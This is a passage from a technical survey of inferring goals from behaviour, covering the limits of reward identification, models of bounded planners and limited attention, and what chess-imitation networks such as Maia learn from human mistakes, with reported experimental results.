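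A third possibility is to require the same planner and reward to explain behaviour in many environments. If the reward may depend only on outcomes, such as points, this excludes R_π, which rewards particular moves. But that restriction is an assumption. Without it, the observer can treat the choice of maze as part of the state, and the theorem applies to the enlarged game. The behaviour in every maze is still consistent with an agent that doesn't care about the third step.

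### Identification when the planner is assumed

Economists have studied how much such assumptions achieve. Their field of dynamic discrete choice concerns people who repeatedly pick from a few options with the future in mind, such as whether to keep a car or trade it in. The standard model fixes p in advance: people maximise their total reward over time, apart from random influences that only they can see. Under the usual assumption about those influences, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as noisy rationality. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s. With the scale of the noise set to 1,

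log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

so behaviour reveals differences between values but not the values themselves.

The remaining freedom in the reward has an exact description. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that it credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Assume that the transition rule is known, along with the discount factor γ, which says how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. Then two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ by a potential, which is a number h(s) attached to each state:

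r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next state. The agent gains h on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so along any route the extra terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which the agent's choices can't affect. A chess player who received a bonus for material but always had to give it back would play as though only the result counted.

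Rawat and Rust warn that this equivalence holds only while the transition rule stays the same. If the rule changes, as with the door in the junction game, two previously indistinguishable rewards can lead to different behaviour.

Another reward that always fits is r(s, a) = log π(a | s), a close relative of R_π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this reward preserves the differences in value between policies, so it can rank policies in the original environment even though the true reward is unknown. This requires the demonstrator to be optimal apart from the noise. If the demonstrator reliably goes left in far, the log-policy reward ranks going left above going right.

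To identify a single reward function, economists often assume that they know the reward of one anchor action in every state, for example zero for a reader who gives up on a serial. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of free choice probabilities, and the equations have one solution. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions elsewhere. Alternatively, observing the agent under two sufficiently different transition rules determines the reward up to a constant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that narrowing down the reward requires further restrictions or extra environments.

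Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on agents with limited rationality. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) covers one kind, people for whom attention is costly. In its benchmark case, which leaves out unobserved differences between people, a researcher can infer one part of their utility and the cost of attention from their choices, even when their beliefs are wrong and the researcher does not know them. A researcher who does not know those beliefs can recover only certain features of the other part of utility. The researcher can infer both the cost of attention and the preferences because the model specifies in advance how that cost affects choices.

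### Rewards from demonstrators who all make mistakes

An observer can assume only a limit on how badly a planner does, rather than assuming a particular planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit ε_k on how far that demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. A reward function is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit under that reward.

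In the junction game, the planner averages 9.3 points out of a possible 10, a shortfall of 0.7, so a declared limit of 1 point on the shortfall keeps the true reward, R. The limit excludes the opposite reward, −R, because under it the planner averages −9.3 when it could have scored −3, a shortfall of 6.3. The limit does not exclude the zero reward or R_π, because the planner has no shortfall under either.

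Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator tries enough previously untried actions and has a small enough declared limit. They also prove that the truly best policy is close to optimal under the remaining rewards if either some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally or every seriously wrong reward is excluded by some demonstrator's limit. The second condition does not require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Both guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward.

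In one experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one shortcut. Under the inferred reward, the best policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, the shortfall hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, each demonstrator could use one tool correctly. Under the learned scoring, a fully correct answer scored higher than a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five.

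The improvement comes from demonstrators who make different mistakes. A second record from the same bounded planner, with the same policy and limit, does not change the set of feasible rewards. A reward that is the same everywhere stays feasible no matter how many demonstrators there are, so the method has to choose among the feasible rewards. It favors rewards under which the demonstrators clearly outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. If the demonstrators' limits are unknown, the researchers suggest treating them as settings to tune.

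### What an observer can infer and what a network stores

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from a policy, not what a network contains after training on that policy. An observer who has only the moves cannot tell whether (p, R) or (p_π, 0) produced them. But a trained student's weights compute its moves in a particular way, whether or not the moves reveal what that way is.

In the junction game, a table with the entries "near: right" and "far: left" makes the same moves as a two-step search. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any reward is compatible with either one. However, only the search has a depth setting, which someone could raise from two steps to three.

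The theorem therefore does not rule out an imitator acquiring the planner's objective. Training might favour a network that represents the objective, even though networks that do not represent it could produce the same moves. But a perfect imitation score does not prove that a student has acquired the objective, as the previous section showed. The network that results from training depends on the architecture, the data and the training procedure. A network with too few weights to memorise a large record has to compress it, but it might do so with a search, stored predictions or rules of thumb. A student may also have learned from more than the moves. For example, a language model's training data may include chess books that state the objective.

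Examining a planner's internals can reveal its objective when its moves don't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls against Bob with a strong poker hand. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but their code shows which one is trying to win the money.

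That reading relies on the variables meaning what their names suggest, and a network's internal values have no names. Even in chess code, a number's meaning depends on how the rest of the program uses it. The depth-limited search described earlier flips the sign of its score at every ply, so half the scores are the negative of the position's value to the player. An investigator who saw only one of those scores could easily conclude that the program's objective was to lose.

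## Can a planner's limits be told apart from its wants?

An observer who cannot read the planner's code has to assume something about its limits. The assumption matters because a limit and a want can produce the same moves. In the junction game, the planner goes right when the 10 is two steps away and left when it is three steps away. It could be searching for points only two steps ahead, or it could see the whole corridor and dislike walking. Suppose it sees everything but loses 5 points for every step. When the 10 is two steps away, going right is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and going left is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so it goes right. When the 10 is three steps away, going right is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and going left is still worth −2, so it goes left.

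More varied data would distinguish these two agents. If the prize three steps away were 100 points, the agent that dislikes walking would go right, since 100 − 15 is 85. The two-step planner would still see nothing there and take the 3 points. But no prize would distinguish the two-step planner from an agent that doesn't care what happens after two steps, so the observer has to exclude that agent by assumption.

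### Mistakes as noise

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, which is noisy rationality written as a formula:

π(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λ Q(s, b))

Here Q is the long-run value, as before, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number λ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very large λ it almost always takes the best action. With two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(λ × the difference in value). In the junction game, going right is worth 7 points more in both training cases, so a λ of about 0.31 gives odds of roughly 9 to 1 in each.

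Some versions of the model let λ vary between states to allow for differences in skill, but even these don't reproduce the planner's moves. Unless λ is negative, the better action is at least as likely as any other, so the model can treat the planner's move to the left, which is actually a reliable mistake, as no worse than a coin toss. An observer who keeps the Boltzmann model and adjusts the reward instead can fit the record perfectly with the dislike of walking, but would then be wrongly attributing the planner's limits to its preferences.

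The underlying problem, as Jacob and colleagues object, is that the formula ignores how hard it is to discover an action's value.

### A hidden budget

Their alternative, the latent inference budget model, makes the amount of search an explicit quantity. "Latent" means that the observer never sees it. The model works as follows:

1. Before each move, the agent draws a budget β, which is a number of search steps. The distribution of budgets has parameters η, and each agent or group of agents has its own.
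2. The agent searches for β steps using its reward function, then chooses a move based on what it has found so far.
3. The observer, who sees only the move, calculates its probability under every possible budget and averages these, weighting each budget by its probability under η.
4. The observer adjusts η and the reward parameters θ together until the recorded moves are as probable as possible.

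In symbols, the observer looks for the θ and η that maximise

Σ log Σ_β p(β | η) π(a | s; R_θ, β)

where the outer sum runs over the recorded moves.

In the junction game, an agent with a budget of one step would go left in both training cases, an agent with a budget of two would go right in the first and left in the second, and an agent with any larger budget would go right in both. Only a budget of two therefore fits the record. The record constrains the reward much less. If the agent always takes the best move it finds, any prize worth more than 3 points, such as 4 or 400, fits equally well.

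Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. Each further step takes a fixed amount of time. One run up to the largest budget therefore gives the answers for all the smaller ones. Breadth-first search, which examines all routes of one length before any longer ones, and Monte Carlo tree search both work this way.

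They tested the budget model in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The simulated agents judged a position by an average of the exit rewards that gave nearer exits more weight and ignored walls. They looked ahead 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps and tended to choose the move that led to the best position within reach. On new states, the budget model predicted the exact next move 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, 16 per cent for a search with a fixed depth of 20, and 5 per cent for a model with no search.

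Jacob and colleagues generated the routes with the same model they then fitted, so these figures come from ideal conditions. Even so, the model got more than half the moves wrong. It recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted λ of the Boltzmann model barely differed between the agents. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards, which would mean that the model recovered the limit better than the objective. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the simulated agents also chose with some randomness, and even the correct rewards would not have predicted every move. Jacob and colleagues report how well the inferred budgets matched the true ones, but give no such comparison for the rewards.

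With human data, prediction scores are a poor guide to whether a model has found the limit. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. Every version of the model, including one with no such reasoning, identified the colour about 83 or 84 per cent of the time. The fitted budgets still differed sensibly between pairs. The weakest pairs looked like people who use words literally, and the stronger pairs like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who consider how the listener will understand them.

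The chess experiment used games between people on Lichess. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million moves to suggest moves and estimate the value of positions. They then added a Monte Carlo tree search and used a smaller set of moves to fit the distribution of search lengths for each group of players. The network alone predicted 42.06 per cent of moves, and adding a search of fixed length raised this to 43.64 per cent. The budget model, which uses the fitted distributions of search lengths, predicted 44.15 to 44.17 per cent, depending on how the researchers grouped the players. A rival method, which varies the weight the search gives the network's suggestions, predicted 43.61 to 43.84 per cent.

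These gains are small. With about 12,000 test moves, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.45 percentage points, although comparing models on the same moves reduces the uncertainty somewhat. More persuasively, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. But the chess experiment doesn't show that the method can separate limits from wants, because it assumed that all the players wanted to win and fixed the value estimates before fitting any budgets.

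### Learning the planner as well as the reward

Modelling a hidden budget helps only if the observer knows which search the budget limits. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the whole planner from data, using a value iteration network. Value iteration works out how good each square of a maze is by repeatedly combining the square's reward with the values of its neighbours. The network approximates this process with adjustable weights, so training can change how it plans.

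The network takes a maze and a reward function and returns a policy. With a known reward, training adjusts the weights until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's. With fixed weights, the same procedure runs in reverse and adjusts the reward until this planner would behave as the demonstrator did. Shah and colleagues combined the two operations in two ways, both of which assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes:

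- **With some known rewards.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 mazes whose rewards the observer knows, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **With no known rewards.** The observer assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts its weights and the rewards together on 8,000 mazes.

All the demonstrators were simulated. One had no bias and one had a short horizon. Two overvalued immediate rewards. Of these, the naive one gave in to nearby temptations, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a detour around it. An overconfident one overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and an underconfident one underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula.

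Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by giving it to an optimal planner and measuring how much true reward that planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows part of the results. The last four columns use the network as the planner. The first column uses an exact calculation instead and assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, optimality assumed | Network, optimality assumed | Network, Boltzmann assumed | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known |
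|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Short horizon | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| No bias, noisy | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Short horizon, noisy | 83.4 | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

(For the unbiased demonstrator and no known rewards, the main text of the paper gives 86.2 instead of 88.5.)

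Among the methods that use the network, learning the planner gave the best averages. But the network is an inaccurate planner. Even with an unbiased demonstrator, where there is no bias to learn, replacing the exact calculation with the network lowers performance by about 11 percentage points. The exact planner also did better on every biased demonstrator without noise, even though it relies on the false assumption that they had no bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases.

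The noisy demonstrators complicate this conclusion. The exact planner does very badly on several of them, and its average is well below that of either learning method. An exact planner that allowed for noise would be a fairer comparison in those cases. Learning a bias helps most clearly with the noisy demonstrator that takes a detour around temptation, where learning from known rewards scores 98.8 and the Boltzmann assumption scores 74.5. Learning the planner brought no benefit for a short horizon without noise, the limit that matters most in the junction game. One likely reason is that a demonstrator who never notices distant rewards leaves little evidence of where they are.

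Shah and colleagues also tested their method for unknown rewards without first training the network to imitate an optimal planner. With the unbiased demonstrator, this version was the best at predicting moves in mazes with new walls, at 72.4 per cent compared with 63.6 per cent for the full method. But its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. This version did not rule out the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it found a planner and a reward that predicted moves well in combination but were useless separately.

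### Limits of attention

A planner can also plan badly because it ignores part of the situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit with the reward known in advance. An agent drives across a grid towards a goal worth 100 points. It loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and on ice it slips sideways with a probability of 0.4. Before setting off, the agent decides which objects to think about, weighing their importance against the effort of keeping them in mind, and then plans as though the others did not exist. A driver with a moderate bias towards ignoring ice crosses one patch, while a driver with a strong bias crosses two and risks hitting the parked cars. An observer who assumed full attention would have to attribute these routes to some feature of the reward.

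Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 routes each. They recovered a bias towards ignoring cones more accurately than one towards ignoring parked cars. Because hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty, a driver usually attends to parked cars despite this bias, so it seldom affects the route. The most dangerous biases can therefore be the hardest to detect in a record of ordinary behaviour.

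### Inferring a goal from a plan that failed

Planners can make mistakes that they cannot undo. Suppose an agent in a maze wants a gem behind two locked doors. Each key works only once, and the agent uses its only key on the first door without first collecting another for the second. It can no longer reach the gem, but a person watching would probably still guess which gem it wanted.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. For each plan, the agent draws a random budget, which is the number of states it may examine. It then runs a noisy version of A* search, a method that prefers states with a low total of the cost so far and the estimated cost still to come. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has. The estimate, called a heuristic, lets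 the agent move towards a distant goal before it has found a route there. The junction planner cannot do this because it counts everything unseen as zero.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers an agent's goal by keeping a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. With each new observation, the method extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted it. Occasionally, it drops unlikely hypotheses, copies likely ones, and tries changes to their goals and plans. It doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every possible goal.

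Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a Boltzmann-based one on four kinds of task. Three quarters of the way through an agent's actions, their method ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of the gem problems, 91 per cent of problems about spelling words with blocks and 87 per cent of problems about attacks on computer servers. The Boltzmann method scored 33, 56 and 5 per cent. On a simple taxi task, however, the Boltzmann method scored 92 per cent and theirs scored 67.

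Much of this advantage comes from faster computation. The Boltzmann method had to calculate values across very large numbers of states and often failed to finish. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the agents' routes in advance, so it could concentrate on the relevant states, it ranked the true goal first more often than their method did at that stage in all four tasks. The results on failed and roundabout plans are stronger evidence for modelling the planning itself. In a pilot study of ten routes, six of which went wrong in some way, their method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method.

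*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to three sources of error. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one and stack blocks that spell "paer" when it wants "pear". It may also plan too little, as with the keys, or carry out a good plan badly and drop a block in the wrong place. The extended model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the gem task and 0.86 in the block task. In one gem problem, as soon as the agent wasted its key on the way to the red gem, people concluded that the red gem was its goal. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

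The Boltzmann model nevertheless did well on short-sighted plans in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes took only one or two actions to undo and so looked much like slips. Noise apparently models a limited search well enough when the resulting mistakes are brief. Both correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may share the same wrong assumptions about an agent.

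### Explaining a robot demonstration

The methods above choose between a few listed goals or infer the rewards in a known maze. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the same idea to robots that must learn a household task from one to three demonstrations, where nobody can list all the possible intentions. The system first turns camera images into a description of the objects. A vision-language model then writes short Python programs that might express what the demonstrator intended, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be if that were the intention. The model uses the scores to revise its programs, and the system runs the best one in a new scene.

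The score compares what the demonstrator did with other ways of reaching the goal. A detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. If the demonstrator keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, a program that specifies only that the mug must reach the coaster scores poorly, because few of the easy ways to move it there would happen to keep it upright.

On 25 tasks of moving shapes around a flat surface, the learned programs succeeded in 30 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figures were 19 and 22 per cent. On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, the system recovered the intention in three. Its plans were correct in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the three-demonstration figure fell to 10 per cent.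 These percentages describe only the plans, and the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects when carrying them out.

Zandonati and colleagues treat the demonstrator as a planner bounded by Boltzmann noise, applied once to the choice of strategy and once to the movements. The model favours strategies with many easy ways to carry them out, so it accounts for how hard a plan is to execute, but it has no hidden search budget. If a person took a detour because they hadn't noticed the shortcut, the model would tend to treat the detour as part of the task.

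### What the observer must know beforehand

Each method fixes some part of the problem and infers the rest.

| Method | What the observer must supply | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent budgets in mazes | The maze, the search algorithm and the form of its heuristic | Exit rewards and each agent's budget |
| Latent budgets in chess | The rules, the search algorithm, value estimates and the aim of winning | Budgets for groups of players |
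| Learned planner, some rewards known | The mazes, the rewards in most of them, and a planner that stays the same | The planner, then the remaining rewards |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | The mazes, and a planner that stays the same and is close to optimal | The planner and the rewards |
| Attention-aware inverse planning | The environment, the rewards and the kinds of object that an agent might ignore | Biases of attention |
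| Sequential Inverse Plan Search | The environment, a list of goals, the search algorithm, its heuristic and the typical budget | The goal and the current plan |
| Extension to three kinds of mistake | All of the above, plus the ways in which goals get confused and actions go wrong | The intended goal |
| Rational Inverse Reasoning | The robot's possible actions, a planner, the costs of movement and a model trained on what people plausibly want | A program for the task |

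Only two methods, the maze version of latent budgets and the learned planner with no known rewards, infer both a general limit and a reward function from the same behaviour. Jacob and colleagues tested the first and Shah and colleagues tested the second, both on simulated agents.

A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can be harmless, or it can make inferences about the agent's goal much less accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran their method on agents that differed from its model of them. In the gem problems, accuracy fell from 73 to 53 per cent when the agents gave up searching much sooner than the method's model of them did. In the block problems, it fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents used a cruder heuristic. They attribute part of this to the agents' highly random behaviour, which reveals less about any goal. On routes produced by five people, whose planning method was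 unknown, accuracy was 79 per cent for gems and 73 per cent for blocks.

An observer who doesn't want to specify a planner can judge the quality of demonstrations instead. Kim and colleagues describe methods that learn from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, although their own method requires a declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. Under certain conditions, a reward learned from such a ranking can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. The ranking doesn't show whether the worse demonstrations resulted from shallow search, poor attention or careless execution.

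## Which of the planner's mistakes does a student pick up?

A student trained by behavioral cloning learns to predict the planner's next move, good or bad. It doesn't have to interpret the planner's mistakes, as an observer trying to infer the planner's objective would. Whether the student repeats a mistake depends mostly on how regularly the planner makes it and on how the student chooses moves from its predictions.

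### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose one chess position comes up many times in a record of games. In the first case, the players choose the best move 60 per cent of the time and each of four weaker moves 10 per cent of the time. In the second case, they choose the best move 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong move 70 per cent of the time. As in the junction game, the log loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these frequencies, so with enough data it learns them in both cases.

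The student still has to pick a move. It can sample, drawing a move at random according to these probabilities, or it can always play the most probable one. A setting called the temperature, τ, covers the range in between. The student raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most probable move approaches 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move in the first case has a value of 0.36 before rescaling and each of the four others has 0.01, so the best move ends up with a probability of 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent.

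| How the student chooses | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 10% | 84% |
| Most probable move | 0% | 100% |

Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the players' error rate in both cases. Playing the most probable move removes every mistake in the first case but makes the student worse than the players in the second. The planner in the junction game wrongly goes left every time the prize is three steps away, so a student that has learned its moves exactly will repeat the mistake at any temperature.

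Whether a mistake looks random also depends on what the student can observe. The record in the first case could come from a single player who plays the best move half the time and otherwise picks at random among all five moves, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It could also come from ten players, six of whom always play the best move while the other four each always make a different mistake. Those four mistakes are systematic, but a student that can't tell the players apart will make none of them if it always plays the most probable move.

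### Maia and the mistakes of chess players

Online chess games are a very large record of human mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used games from Lichess, where the average rating was 1525, to train nine networks called Maia. There is one network for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games. A Maia network takes the current position and the previous 12 plies (six moves by each player) and outputs a probability for every move. Its prediction is the most probable move. It doesn't use tree search, because adding it made the predictions worse.

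The researchers tested each network on about 500,000 positions from every rating band. They left out the first ten plies of each game, the fastest kinds of game, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

| Players the network learned from | Players it predicted best | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
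| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Accuracy fell on either side of these peaks, to 46 per cent when the 1900 network predicted the moves of players rated 1100. The networks had therefore learned something about how players at a particular level choose moves.

Limiting a chess program's search depth causes it to make mistakes, but mostly not the ones that weak human players make. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, which searched from 1 to 15 plies deep. The versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. Even for weak players, the best predictor was usually one of the deepest searches.

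All the networks were less accurate when the player's move was worse. Part of this decline follows from the arithmetic above. A student that has learned the record perfectly predicts every good move and no mistakes in the first case, and the reverse in the second. A network can match a blunder only if it ranked that blunder first, so the blunders it predicts are mostly ones that many similar players make. Maia still predicted large mistakes better than Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself.

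Some copied habits are visible across many positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) teamed Maia with Leela against Stockfish and compared their suggestions where they disagreed. It looked for biases already documented in people, such as a preference for advancing over retreating and a tendency to follow rules taught in chess clubs. Maia's choices seemed to show most of these biases, although Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move a piece backwards. The study compared Maia only with Leela, so it doesn't show that Maia has each bias as strongly as people do.

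McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chances. Half the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7 per cent of the time from the board alone, and 71.7 per cent when it also received information such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and Stockfish's score for the position. The move-predicting networks did far worse when used for the same task. For positions that had come up repeatedly, a larger version of the blunder network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of players would blunder. The researchers suggest that this task is easier because grouping many decisions reduces noise.

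### Why bad moves are harder to predict

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The new network learned from 169 million games and correctly predicted 53.25 per cent of moves, averaged over three broad groups of players. The best single Maia network predicted 51.39 per cent on the same test.

Maia-2 also became less accurate as moves got worse. Tang and colleagues attribute this to players trying to avoid mistakes, which makes good moves fairly predictable and bad ones more random. Maia-2 was still more accurate than the older networks over most of the range of move quality. It also tended to give the move actually played a higher probability than they did, most clearly for blunders and other serious errors, so some mistakes that the older networks had treated as unlikely were evidently predictable.

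The ratings help because players at one level share mistakes that players at a higher level have stopped making. In about 22 per cent of positions, Maia-2 predicted a weaker move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. The probability it gave the best move rose steadily with the rating in 27 per cent of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the older networks.

Newer predictors seem to be more accurate. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which was trained on Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling individual players, calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that uses the clock and the earlier moves and predicts 55.23 per cent of moves, while a version given only the position predicts 47.61 per cent. The full network is about two percentage points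 above the published figure for Maia-2, but *Otter* did not rerun Maia-2, so the comparison is rough.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also uses the clock and beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points on 1.49 million positions. In critical time trouble, the lead grows to 4.92 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-3 because its developers left time trouble out of its training data. In a better test, shuffling the new network's time inputs so that they no longer matched the positions removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. The moves that players make in a hurry are therefore less random than they appear without clock data.

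Knowing who is playing helps too. *Matilda* reports that earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 points by training Maia further on one player's games, though they needed at least 5,000 games from that player. These gains cover all moves, not only mistakes, but they support the idea that one person's regular habits can look like noise when many players' games are pooled. Some randomness will remain whatever the inputs, because even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, as Tang and colleagues point out.

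### When a student beats its teachers

If most mistakes are scattered, a student that plays the most probable move should play better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when it can beat all of them. They use "transcendence" to mean that the student's average reward is higher than the best individual demonstrator's. In their setting, k demonstrators all face the same kinds of position, and one of them, chosen at random, supplies each move. With unlimited data, the student learns the average of their policies:

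π̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σ π_i(a | s)

A student that samples from this average can't beat the best demonstrator, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature can change this, because it works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat them all by always playing the most probable move.

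They give two situations in which the vote succeeds. In the first, a single demonstrator knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. In the second, each demonstrator is an expert in some positions and guesses in the rest. Suppose that two players each know a different half of the positions, and that every position offers five moves. Each player is right 60 per cent of the time overall. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other guesses, so the best move makes up 60 per cent of the recorded choices and each of the others makes up 10 per cent. A single demonstrator who sometimes picks at random could produce the same record, and a student that plays the most probable move is always right.

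To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, called ChessFormer, on the text of Lichess games. The training text included the moves and the result, but not the board or the rules. The first network learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not outperform the players it learned from.

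Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. In games played by the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

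Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to measure, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may play something like a player rated 1500 with random errors added. But many players share the mistakes that remain at 1500, so those mistakes are not just random errors added to the play of someone rated 2000. This explanation fits the theory, but the evidence comes from three networks, and the measure of diversity covers mainly openings and endgames. The result would be much the same if a network of this size could only learn to play at about 1500 from the text of games.

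Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a more controlled test with invented facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained a small language model on short texts by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The correct answer was usually the most common one, even though only about 20 experts gave it, because the other 80 were spread over many different false answers.

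Voting fails when people share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still beat its sources if experts write more often about what they know than about what they don't. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. A student learning from chess games gets less help of this kind, because players can steer towards openings they know but still have to move when they reach a position they don't understand.

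Transcendence in the chess experiments does not require the model to discover new solutions, because a low temperature only favours moves that were already the most common in the record. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Transcendence also does not show that the student represents the objective, since a low temperature would favour the most common moves whatever the players were trying to achieve.

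### Mistakes that the student adds

Some of a student's mistakes don't appear in the data it learned from. ChessFormer can attempt an illegal move, and in the tests it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts. Lichess players can't make illegal moves, so the network can't have copied this from them. Lowering the temperature suppresses the student's own scattered mistakes as well as the players', so the resulting gain doesn't come only from the vote removing human mistakes.

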